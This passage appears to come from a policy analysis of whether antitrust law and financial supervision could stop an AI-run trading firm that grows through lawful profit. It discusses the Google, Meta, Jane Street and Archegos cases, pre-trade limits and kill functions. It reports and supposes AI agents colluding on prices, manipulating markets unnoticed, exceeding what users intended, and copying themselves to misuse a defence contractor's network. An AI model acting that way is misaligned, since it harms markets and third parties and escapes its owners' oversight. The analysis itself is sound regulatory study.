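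### Google and Meta

Two current cases show how these rules apply to companies with enormous profits. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that it had unlawfully maintained monopolies in online search and search advertising. It did so through contracts that paid phone makers, browser companies and others to make its search engine the exclusive default. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) puts these payments at tens of billions of dollars a year.

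Mehta's final judgment, issued in December 2025, set rules that run for six years, according to Badini (2025) in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. Google must give up exclusive contracts, share some of its data with rivals and supply them with search results. The rules also cover some generative AI products. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement as long as the deal isn't exclusive.

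Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports Google's argument that competing on the merits never breaks the law. The states want Mehta's ruling on payments reversed. *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026) quotes their warning that Google is otherwise "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". This is close to the problem of accumulation, because the judgment restricts how Google may use its money, but Google keeps the money and can go on making more.

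The remedies have also been slow to arrive. They were due to take effect 180 days after the judgment (PPC Land, *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies*), but nearly a year after the judgment, Mehta said he was concerned that the preparations were still dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In a separate case about advertising technology, a judge in Virginia ordered Google to open up its systems but also rejected a break-up (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*).

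Meta did better in court than Google. The FTC sued it in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which the agency had not tried to block at the time. The FTC accused Meta of monopolising "personal social networking services", a market that leaves out TikTok and YouTube. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025 because he found that TikTok and YouTube now compete with it. Defending the ruling, Meta says that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that an appeal court will hear both the Google search case and the Meta case in January 2027.

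The Meta ruling shows why competition law is hard to apply to fast-changing businesses. An agency must define a market and show that the firm dominates it now, but people's use of social media changed a great deal in the five years between the complaint and the ruling. An AI-run firm might change what it sells much faster than Meta did. By the time of a trial, it could be earning most of its money in markets that the complaint didn't cover.

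### Powers that need no wrongdoing

Officials can ask a court to block a merger that is likely to reduce competition substantially, without showing that either firm misbehaved. In the United States, companies must report many deals worth more than about $130 million and then usually wait 30 days before completing them. Merger control can therefore prevent growth instead of reversing it years later. But it applies when a firm buys other businesses, not when it wins customers or builds capacity, so an agent that only reinvested its firm's profits might never have to report anything.

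The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 uses size directly. The European Commission presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it has

- yearly sales in the EU of at least €7.5 billion, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and
- a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

Nobody has to prove that the company abused its position. The Act then imposes duties, such as letting users switch to rival services, but does not limit the company's growth. The Commission can order a gatekeeper to sell part of its business only after repeated breaches. The Act covers only certain services, including search engines, social networks and cloud computing. The trading firm runs no such service, so it could be worth a trillion euros without becoming a gatekeeper.

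British officials can go further. In a *market investigation*, the Competition and Markets Authority examines a whole market and can order changes if some feature harms competition, even if every firm has obeyed the law. In 2009 its predecessor used this power to order BAA, the owner of Heathrow and six other British airports, to sell three of them. BAA challenged the order in court but eventually sold all three.

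Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. After investigating a sector, the authority can order remedies if it finds a significant and lasting disruption of competition. It can make a firm sell part of its business only as a last resort, and only if the firm is dominant or exceptionally important across several markets.

The BAA case shows that officials can have grounds to halt a profitable firm that has done nothing wrong, but only if its market works badly. Passengers in London had few airports outside BAA's control, whereas the trading firm's clients can move their money to many rivals.

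### Three per cent of forty markets

Imagine a group of AI-run firms, all with the same owner, that has 3% of the sales in each of 40 markets. If customers spend $50 billion a year in each market, the group's sales are

0.03 × $50 billion × 40 = $60 billion a year.

It takes in all this money without dominating any market, and it could easily grow by buying competitors. Officials usually judge a merger with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A market with a single firm scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

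(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

If the group buys another firm with 3% of a market, the index there rises by 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 points. Under their 2023 guidelines, the American agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either brings the total above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The group could therefore make such a purchase in all 40 markets, doubling its sales to $120 billion, without coming near a 100-point rise in any of them. For a merger of two equal firms to raise the index by 100 points, each would need just over 7% of the market. If the group entered a new market by buying a firm there, the index wouldn't change, because the group had no share of that market before.

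The group could grow much larger by expanding without mergers. With 30% of every market, it would have sales of $600 billion a year, not far below those of Walmart or Amazon. Yet its share of each market would still be below the 33% that Hand thought was certainly not a monopoly.

This may be the right result for competition, since customers in every market have plenty of other sellers. But the worry about accumulation is how much an agent could buy in total, how many people would depend on it, and how much influence its owner would have over politicians. The Second Circuit thought this kind of worry had helped to inspire the Sherman Act, finding that Congress had wanted to end "great aggregations of capital because of the helplessness of the individual before them". American judges have since concentrated on prices, output and innovation.

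A few countries do consider companies' economic power across markets. Since 2021, Germany's competition authority has been able to impose special rules on digital companies of exceptional importance, taking into account their financial strength and access to resources as well as their market shares. South Korea restricts shareholdings between companies in its largest business groups, which it identifies by their total assets. A 2013 Israeli law requires officials to consider concentration in the whole economy before granting certain licences or public assets to the largest groups.

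The Israeli rule comes the closest of these to providing a ground for halting accumulation, because officials could refuse a group for being too large overall. But it works only where a firm needs something from the state, as with the permits in Texas.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Many separate firms could also gain market power together if their agents kept prices high. Competition law is strictest about price fixing. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and people who fix prices can go to prison. But prosecutors must prove an agreement, because firms that watch each other's prices and separately decide to keep their own high are not breaking the law.

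The cartels that agents arranged by email in the vending-machine simulations would probably meet this test in a real market, and the emails would be strong evidence. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, so the firm is liable for what it does. The high prices that simulated programs reached without communicating are much harder to challenge.

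The best-known American case falls between these two situations. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords supplied confidential data that the software then used to advise all of them. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. It promised to stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, and to train its models on confidential data only if the data is at least a year old. It admitted no wrongdoing, paid the government no fine, and can still sell its software.

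Sharing a supplier is not enough to prove an agreement between competitors. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had restrained trade by licensing the same pricing software. The guests who sued did not argue on appeal that the hotels had pooled confidential data through the software.

California has made such cases easier to bring. Its law AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone into adopting the prices the method recommends. Complaints under California's competition law also no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the firms. Plaintiffs must still prove an agreement unless there was coercion.

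Suppose a thousand separately owned trading firms run copies of one AI model, and the copies all learn to trade cautiously, which raises everyone's profits. No owner has sent data to another or promised anything. A court might infer an agreement if the owners chose the model because they knew their rivals used it and that it would protect their profits, but there is probably no offence if they chose it because it was good. If one person owned all thousand firms outright, there would be no conspiracy to prove, since American law treats a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiaries as a single firm.

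Even a successful case would normally end the collusion but leave the firms in business. Fines in the EU can reach 10% of worldwide sales, but a firm growing by 40% a year would soon make up the loss.

### Computing power bought at the market price

Competition law does very little to restrict a firm that pays the market price for chips, electricity and data centres, because these purchases don't exclude rivals as long as rivals can buy the same things. American merger rules also exempt goods that a firm buys in the ordinary course of business, so an agent could order a large quantity of chips without notifying regulators in advance. It might have to report the purchase of a company that owned data centres.

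The legal position is less obvious if the agent buys so much that its rivals run short. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill claimed that a larger competitor had driven up the price of logs to force it out of business. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the sawmill had to show that the high bids had caused the competitor to sell its lumber at a loss, and that the competitor was likely to recover the loss later.

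An agent that makes a profit on the computing power it buys would pass this test however much it bought, so profit is close to a legal defence. The case against a firm would be stronger if it signed exclusive contracts covering most of the supply, as Google did with default placement. Otherwise, the firm could normally keep even a large amount of computing power for its own use, because *Trinko* leaves very little room for a duty to share with rivals.

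Competition authorities do look at computing power, but they focus mainly on the companies that sell it. In July 2025 the British authority found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud computing and that customers struggled to switch suppliers. In November 2025 the European Commission began to examine whether the two companies' cloud services should count as gatekeepers even though they fall short of the usual thresholds. Remedies would probably make computing power cheaper and switching easier. This would help most customers, but it would also help an agent move to another supplier if its own had closed its account out of caution.

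### Time, and what a break-up would leave

The large cases have taken years, even when the government won.

| Case | Began | Result | Time to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 | Break-up upheld in 1911 | about 5 years |
| Alcoa | 1937 | Monopoly ruling in 1945 | about 8 years |
| AT&T | 1974 | Break-up took effect in 1984 | about 9 years |
| BAA (United Kingdom) | 2007 | Last airport sold in 2013 | about 6 years |
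| Google search | 2020 | Final judgment in 2025, under appeal | about 5 years |
| Meta | 2020 | Meta won in 2025, under appeal | about 5 years |

TIME's *MONOPOLY* (1945) reported that the Alcoa suit had ended after eight years, but the argument over remedies continued until 1950. A judge then declined to break up the company, partly because the government had sold wartime aluminium plants to two new competitors. He only ordered the main shareholders to give up their stakes in either Alcoa or its Canadian sister company.

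During a five-year case, a firm that grew by 40% a year would become more than five times as large, and one that doubled every year would become 32 times as large. Courts and authorities can sometimes order temporary measures, but they rarely do. The European Commission's 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom was its first in 18 years. Only merger control regularly acts before such a firm could grow much larger.

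The AT&T case suggests that a company can be broken up even when the public depends on it. Most American households relied on AT&T for telephone service, so nobody could have shut it down, but the break-up went ahead because the local networks kept running under separate management. A court could divide an AI-run firm in the same way without cutting off its customers.

The AT&T break-up worked because each new company had its own managers, who had reason to compete. If a court divided a trading firm run by an AI agent into ten companies and each kept a copy of that agent, the copies might still share an aim and act alike without communicating. Each copy would control less, but together they would control as much as before. To halt the accumulation, the court would also have to remove the agent, and competition law gives judges no obvious reason to ask who or what makes a company's decisions.

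## Whether financial supervision can stop a profitable trader

Financial supervisors can act much faster than competition authorities. They license firms, watch trading every day, and can sometimes freeze an account before a court hears the case. The AI-run trading firm is the kind of business they oversee. But they wrote most of their rules to stop traders from cheating others, disrupting markets or losing borrowed money, and a firm can make steady profits without doing any of these.

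### The controls in the order an agent would meet them

Before opening an account for a company, an American bank or broker must run a know-your-customer check, which includes identifying one person who controls the company and anyone who owns at least 25% of it. The bank or broker must also report transactions of $5,000 or more if it suspects a crime or can't see a lawful purpose. Its staff may be curious about large profits, but they have no reason to report them if the source is obvious.

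A few ownership checks become stricter as holdings grow. Legal 500's *AIF And FPI Disclosures* (2026) describes how India makes some foreign investors name the individuals behind them. One trigger is holding more than ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) of Indian shares.

Once the firm starts trading, its orders pass through its broker's automatic checks. The SEC's *market access rule*, published in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), requires brokers to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or look like mistakes. The limit applies to a customer's combined orders, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). Surveillance staff must also receive a report immediately after each trade.

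Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that ordinary monitoring will work on agents that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. Pre-trade limits partly avoid this problem because software applies them to every order, whatever the agent's reason for placing it, but for the same reason they can't reveal whether an agent is loyal or treacherous.

Profit tends to raise these limits. If a broker allows positions of up to five times a customer's capital, a firm whose profits double its capital from $10 million to $20 million may have its limit raised from $50 million to $100 million. Some brokers are also careless with these limits. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that set unreasonable limits or had no procedure to reverse temporary increases.

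In the EU, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Its compliance staff must have access to this *kill function*, or be able to reach somebody who does. The function exists for emergencies, such as a program that floods the market with orders. It doesn't sell what the firm already owns, and a firm has little reason to use it when trading is going well.

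A trader that keeps growing will eventually have to file reports. A trader in American shares must register with the SEC as a *large trader* once it trades $20 million or 2 million shares in a day, or ten times as much in a month. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a public company's voting shares must disclose the stake. Officials and the public can learn from these reports who is trading or who owns a company, but neither rule requires anyone to stop.

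American regulators and exchanges set *position limits*, which cap how many futures contracts a trader may hold in certain commodities, such as wheat or silver, with exceptions for businesses that use futures to protect themselves against price changes. These limits apply regardless of how honest or profitable the trader is, but each covers only one market.

Finally, a trader who borrows or deals in futures must put up a deposit, called *margin*. If the position loses money, the broker demands more, and sells the position if the trader can't pay. A winning trader has the opposite experience. Suppose the firm has bought 1,000 silver futures, each for 5,000 ounces. If silver rises by $1 in a day, the firm receives

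1,000 × 5,000 × $1 = $5 million

that evening, and can use it to buy more.

| Control | What triggers it | Effect of steady profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership checks | Opening an account, sometimes large holdings | None by itself |
| Pre-trade limits | An order that is too large or looks mistaken | Often raises the limit |
| Kill function | An emergency | None |
| Large-trader and 5% reports | Volume of trading, or a stake in one company | Makes a report more likely as the firm grows |
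| Position limits | Too many contracts in one market | Stops growth in that market only |
| Margin calls | Losses, or a higher required deposit | Supplies cash |

Profit alone triggers none of these controls. It can lead to a report or a position limit if the firm uses the money to trade more, but both apply equally to a large trader who is losing money.

### Exchanges that stopped the winners

Exchanges have nevertheless stopped traders who were making money. The brothers Nelson Bunker and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, spent much of the 1970s buying silver and silver futures. With a few partners, they came to control well over 100 million ounces. Silver rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to about $50 in mid-January 1980.

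On 7 January 1980, COMEX, the New York exchange where much of this trading took place, capped the number of silver futures each trader could hold. On 21 January, it allowed only trades that closed existing positions. The price fell steeply. The brothers had borrowed heavily, and by late March they could no longer meet their margin calls. Silver dropped below $11, and banks lent $1.1 billion to keep the brothers from defaulting.

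COMEX acted without waiting for a court to find that the Hunts had broken the law. A civil jury didn't find that they had conspired to manipulate the market until 1988. An exchange can change its own rules in an afternoon, without the years of proof that break-up cases require.

The Hunts complained that several members of the exchange's board had bet on a fall in the price. If the Hunts were right, some of the people who halted them gained by doing so, which is the reverse of step 4 in the chain. Powerful people are often on the losing side of a profitable trader's trades. But the brothers had to sell their silver because they were in debt, not because of the rule change alone. A trader that had bought with its own money could have kept the metal and waited.

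The London Metal Exchange treated winners even more harshly in March 2022. Traders who had bet against nickel rushed to buy it back, and the price more than doubled within hours to over $100,000 a tonne. The exchange feared that some of its members would default, so it suspended trading and cancelled about $12 billion of that day's trades. This erased the gains of traders whom nobody had accused of wrongdoing. Two of them, the hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, sued the exchange and lost.

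In both cases the exchange responded to an extreme price and the risk that other traders couldn't pay. An AI-run firm that made smaller gains across many markets might never cause either.

### India's order against Jane Street

Jane Street was itself accused in a much larger case in India. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, began looking into the American firm in April 2024, after newspapers reported on a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its secret strategy for Indian options. An *option* is a contract that pays out depending on a future price.

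The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the 3 July 2025 order by SEBI, India's securities regulator. Jane Street made about ₹365 billion (roughly $4.3 billion) in India between January 2023 and March 2025. SEBI used daily profits to choose which days to study, but wrote that "trading profits by themselves are certainly not an indication of any illegality".

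Its main allegation concerns an index of 12 banks' shares. On one day that SEBI examined, trading in options on this index was 353 times as large as trading in the shares. According to SEBI, Jane Street moved the smaller market to profit in the larger one. On 15 days, it allegedly pushed up the index by buying large amounts of the shares and related futures, while taking much bigger option positions that would gain if the index fell. It then sold what it had bought. On three other days, it allegedly traded heavily near the close to influence the final price.

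Over those 18 days, Jane Street lost about ₹2 billion on the shares and futures and made about ₹45 billion on the options. SEBI relied heavily on the losses, because the purchases made little sense except as a way to move the index. A trader whose profits come from better forecasts would leave no such evidence, since it has no reason to lose money deliberately.

SEBI ordered Jane Street to deposit ₹48.4 billion, then about $570 million, in a blocked account and barred it from trading until it did. The sum included gains from three more days in May 2025. The gains from the original 18 days were only about an eighth of Jane Street's profit over the whole period, though SEBI said it still had to investigate the other days. Jane Street deposited the money, and the ban ended on 21 July, 18 days after the order, under the terms that SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) describes.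 But the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026), so the order's effect has lasted much longer than the ban itself.

Jane Street denies manipulation. When the order came out, it told Fortune (2025) that it was committed to following the rules wherever it operates. Its lawyer later told the tribunal hearing its appeal that the bank shares had risen when the firm was selling. The firm also points to two reviews from late 2024, one by the stock exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, which reportedly found no evidence of manipulation. One review covered 16 of the 27 months that SEBI later examined, and the other covered 17.

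Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reports Jane Street's claim that SEBI reopened the matter after a complaint from a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates. If that is true, a competitor again helped start action against a profitable trader. It would also be a reason for caution, because a rival may complain about an honest trader simply for being better.

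The appeal has so far been about documents. Jane Street wants records that identify the traders on the other side of its deals, and SEBI says the records are irrelevant because it hasn't alleged that Jane Street colluded with those traders. The tribunal paused SEBI's hearings in September 2025, according to The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*. It reserved its decision on the documents on 21 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). By then, more than 15 months after the order, nobody had ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the market.

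SEBI acted before a full investigation partly because it feared that the money would leave India. Two foreign companies in the group had made about ₹327 billion but held an average of only about ₹156 billion in Indian shares and government bonds in early 2025, so SEBI inferred that they had sent profits abroad. Only about ₹3 billion of their holdings was in shares, so the size test for naming owners would not have applied.

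SEBI also acknowledged that if it was wrong, it might be unable to repair the damage to the firm. Any supervisor who halts a profitable trader early takes this risk, which is a good reason to require evidence of something other than profit.

Indian authorities have continued to focus on conduct. In September 2026 SEBI acted against two related companies that it accused of distorting futures prices to make money on options (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026). A month earlier, India's Supreme Court had held that someone who trades while holding confidential information can be liable for insider trading whether the trade makes or loses money (Mittal, *Insider Trading Presumed When Person Having Confidential Information Trades*, 2026).

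### Losses that exposed weak controls

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital installed faulty software. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the program made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and had to be rescued by investors. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that would block new orders. In 2013 the firm paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

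A working pre-trade limit would probably have prevented most of the damage. Financial controls work best on failures like this one, where the orders were obviously abnormal and the owner wanted them to stop. The same limit would not have stopped a program that made the same amount of money slowly.

Archegos, an American firm that managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, is more troubling because it grew very fast before it failed. Between March 2020 and March 2021, its capital rose from about $1.5 billion to about $36 billion, and its total positions reached about $160 billion. It held most of these positions through contracts with banks, so public filings didn't list it as the owner of the shares. Each bank saw only its own contracts with Archegos.

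When some of the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos couldn't meet its margin calls. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. A jury later convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation, after prosecutors argued that Archegos had lied to the banks about its positions.

The lies were only part of the reason nobody stopped Archegos. Lawyers who investigated for Credit Suisse found that its staff knew Archegos was exceeding the bank's risk limits and had asked for more margin, but didn't insist. The bank had earned only about $16 million from this client in 2020. By the simple rule that weighs profit against expected loss, the business was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such a disaster was below

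$16 million ÷ $5.5 billion ≈ 0.3%.

Archegos is evidence that accumulation can be tolerated in finance. Its banks let the firm's positions grow although they had, or could have demanded, information that should have worried them. But borrowing made both the growth and the collapse possible. An agent that never borrowed would grow more slowly, and no lender would have a reason to ask what it owned.

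### What supervisors have said about AI agents

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the British financial system, warned in an April 2025 report that AI trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The models might also manipulate markets or collude without their managers intending or noticing it. This would be close to the most dangerous form of tolerated accumulation, because the owner would see only the profit. The committee described these behaviors as possibilities and did not report a case.

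The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published a report on AI in October 2025. The report focused on how authorities could monitor AI adoption and on financial firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers. The board can recommend rules to governments but can't impose them.

FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, warned that AI agents might act without human approval or go beyond what their users intended, and that a badly chosen goal could lead them to harm investors or markets. It suggested that brokers restrict what their agents can do and track their actions. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing supervision rules bind brokers whether a person or a program does the work.

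The SEC has moved away from new rules. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive software. It also withdrew a proposal to require disclosure of large positions like those Archegos held.

European law already requires firms that trade by algorithm, including those that use AI, to have a kill function, test their programs and monitor them while they run. The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for high-risk uses of AI, including assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but it doesn't list trading among them. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority reported finding no significant contradictions between the Act and EU banking law.

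In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct, for waiting to see what happened. It recommended stress tests of how the financial system would cope with an AI-related shock. Like the reports on AI agents, the committee's recommendations have no legal force. They also don't call for a limit on how much an agent may earn, so steady profit would give no grounds for a halt even if supervisors adopted all of them.

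### Whether someone is always answerable

A supervisor who wants to stop an agent must find someone to give the order to. In the United States, this has become harder in one respect. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most companies to tell the Treasury which people ultimately owned or controlled them. Officials expected about 32 million companies to report. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only certain foreign companies still have to report.

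Banks and brokers still have to identify the owners of their corporate customers, so the change matters less for a trading firm than for a company with no financial account. But an investigator may have to start with the bank instead of looking up the company in a national register.

The company's directors could also supervise the agent. Arbel and colleagues point out that Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires corporate directors to be natural persons. An AI agent therefore can't sit on a Delaware corporation's board. But some other types of company don't need a board, and a director may approve whatever the agent recommends. Delaware judges can hold directors liable if they make no serious effort to oversee the company, but shareholders can't sue over lawful profit because it isn't a harm.

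Britain goes further with banks and other financial firms by holding named senior managers responsible. The FCA can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. The threat of a fine gives her a personal reason to ask what an agent is doing, but this power too applies only when there has been a breach.

An AI-run firm may have to prove who owns it when it opens a trading account but not when it rents thousands of chips with the profits. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. It had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025, and the proposal wouldn't have covered American customers. Cloud suppliers check payments and often ask business customers for details, but they do this mainly to protect themselves commercially.

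A known owner may also have little idea what her agents did. Arbel and colleagues imagine a customer who lets an AI assistant improve her slow internet connection. The assistant copies itself and consults agents from other companies, and together they route her traffic through a defence contractor's network. When investigators arrive three months later, they easily find the customer, but some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can establish which one decided to use the network.

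Financial markets are better prepared than most settings to stop a profitable agent, because brokers and exchanges keep records that link each order to an account. A supervisor could almost certainly find out which firm had placed an order and freeze its account, even if nobody could explain the agent's reasons. Holding the owner responsible would be harder, because she could say that she never approved the agent's method. Kolt's example, an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it must ask its owner for permission, or whether it may hand work to other agents.

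The A-corp proposal would close several of these gaps, but it would not make lawful growth a reason for a halt.

### Steady profits that leave the market

Suppose the trading firm has a known owner, never borrows, and makes only honest trades. It still spends $6 million a year on computing power, but now uses that power for projects outside finance. It would pass every control described so far. Its bank would see payments to a well-known cloud supplier, an ordinary expense for such a firm.

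The tax authority does look at profit. American companies pay 21% federal tax, so the firm would owe $2.1 million if its whole yearly profit of $10 million were taxable. If it can deduct the $6 million it reinvests in computing as a business expense, it would owe $840,000. Taxes would then slow the firm's growth less if it reinvested the money than if it kept the cash.

The nearest real example of such a firm is probably Medallion, a fund that the American company Renaissance Technologies runs with computer models. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market* estimates that it earned an average of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and more than $100 billion in total. Its owners later agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle a tax dispute, but no authority halted the fund for earning too much, and no great harm seems to have followed from tolerating it. The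 comparison isn't exact, because Medallion borrowed money and people supervised its models.

Medallion also had a limit that no regulator imposed. Renaissance kept the fund at around $10 billion in its later years and paid out the rest, because its strategies worked less well with more money. Large orders move prices against the trader. As a rough rule, the cost per dollar traded rises with the square root of the amount. Suppose a strategy gains 0.2% on each dollar before this cost, and the cost is 0.02% × √Q, where Q is the number of millions traded each day. Its daily profit in millions of dollars is then

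Q × (0.002 − 0.0002 × √Q).

The firm's profit peaks at about $30,000, at about $44 million a day. It falls to about $17,000 at $80 million and to zero at $100 million.

This makes an agent less likely to gather enormous wealth from a single trading strategy. A successful agent will also soon have more money than it can profitably trade, and will have to invest it elsewhere or give it to its owner. If it buys data centres or other companies, most of the accumulation will happen outside the markets that financial supervisors watch.

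Two existing powers come closer to covering this case. In the United States, a council of regulators can place a financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if its failure or its activities could threaten financial stability, even if the company has broken no law. In extreme cases, the Federal Reserve can then make it sell assets. But a firm without debts has no lenders who would lose money if it failed, so the council would have to argue that the firm's activities could threaten financial stability.

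British law lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) restrict a firm's permission to operate if the FCA can't supervise the firm effectively, taking into account how complex the business is. The FCA could use this power against a firm whose AI agent nobody could explain, even if the firm had never lost a client's money. It isn't publicly known to have done so because of an AI agent, and many firms that trade only their own money don't need its permission. If the FCA did withdraw a firm's permission, the trading profits would stop, but the firm would keep the money and computers it already had.
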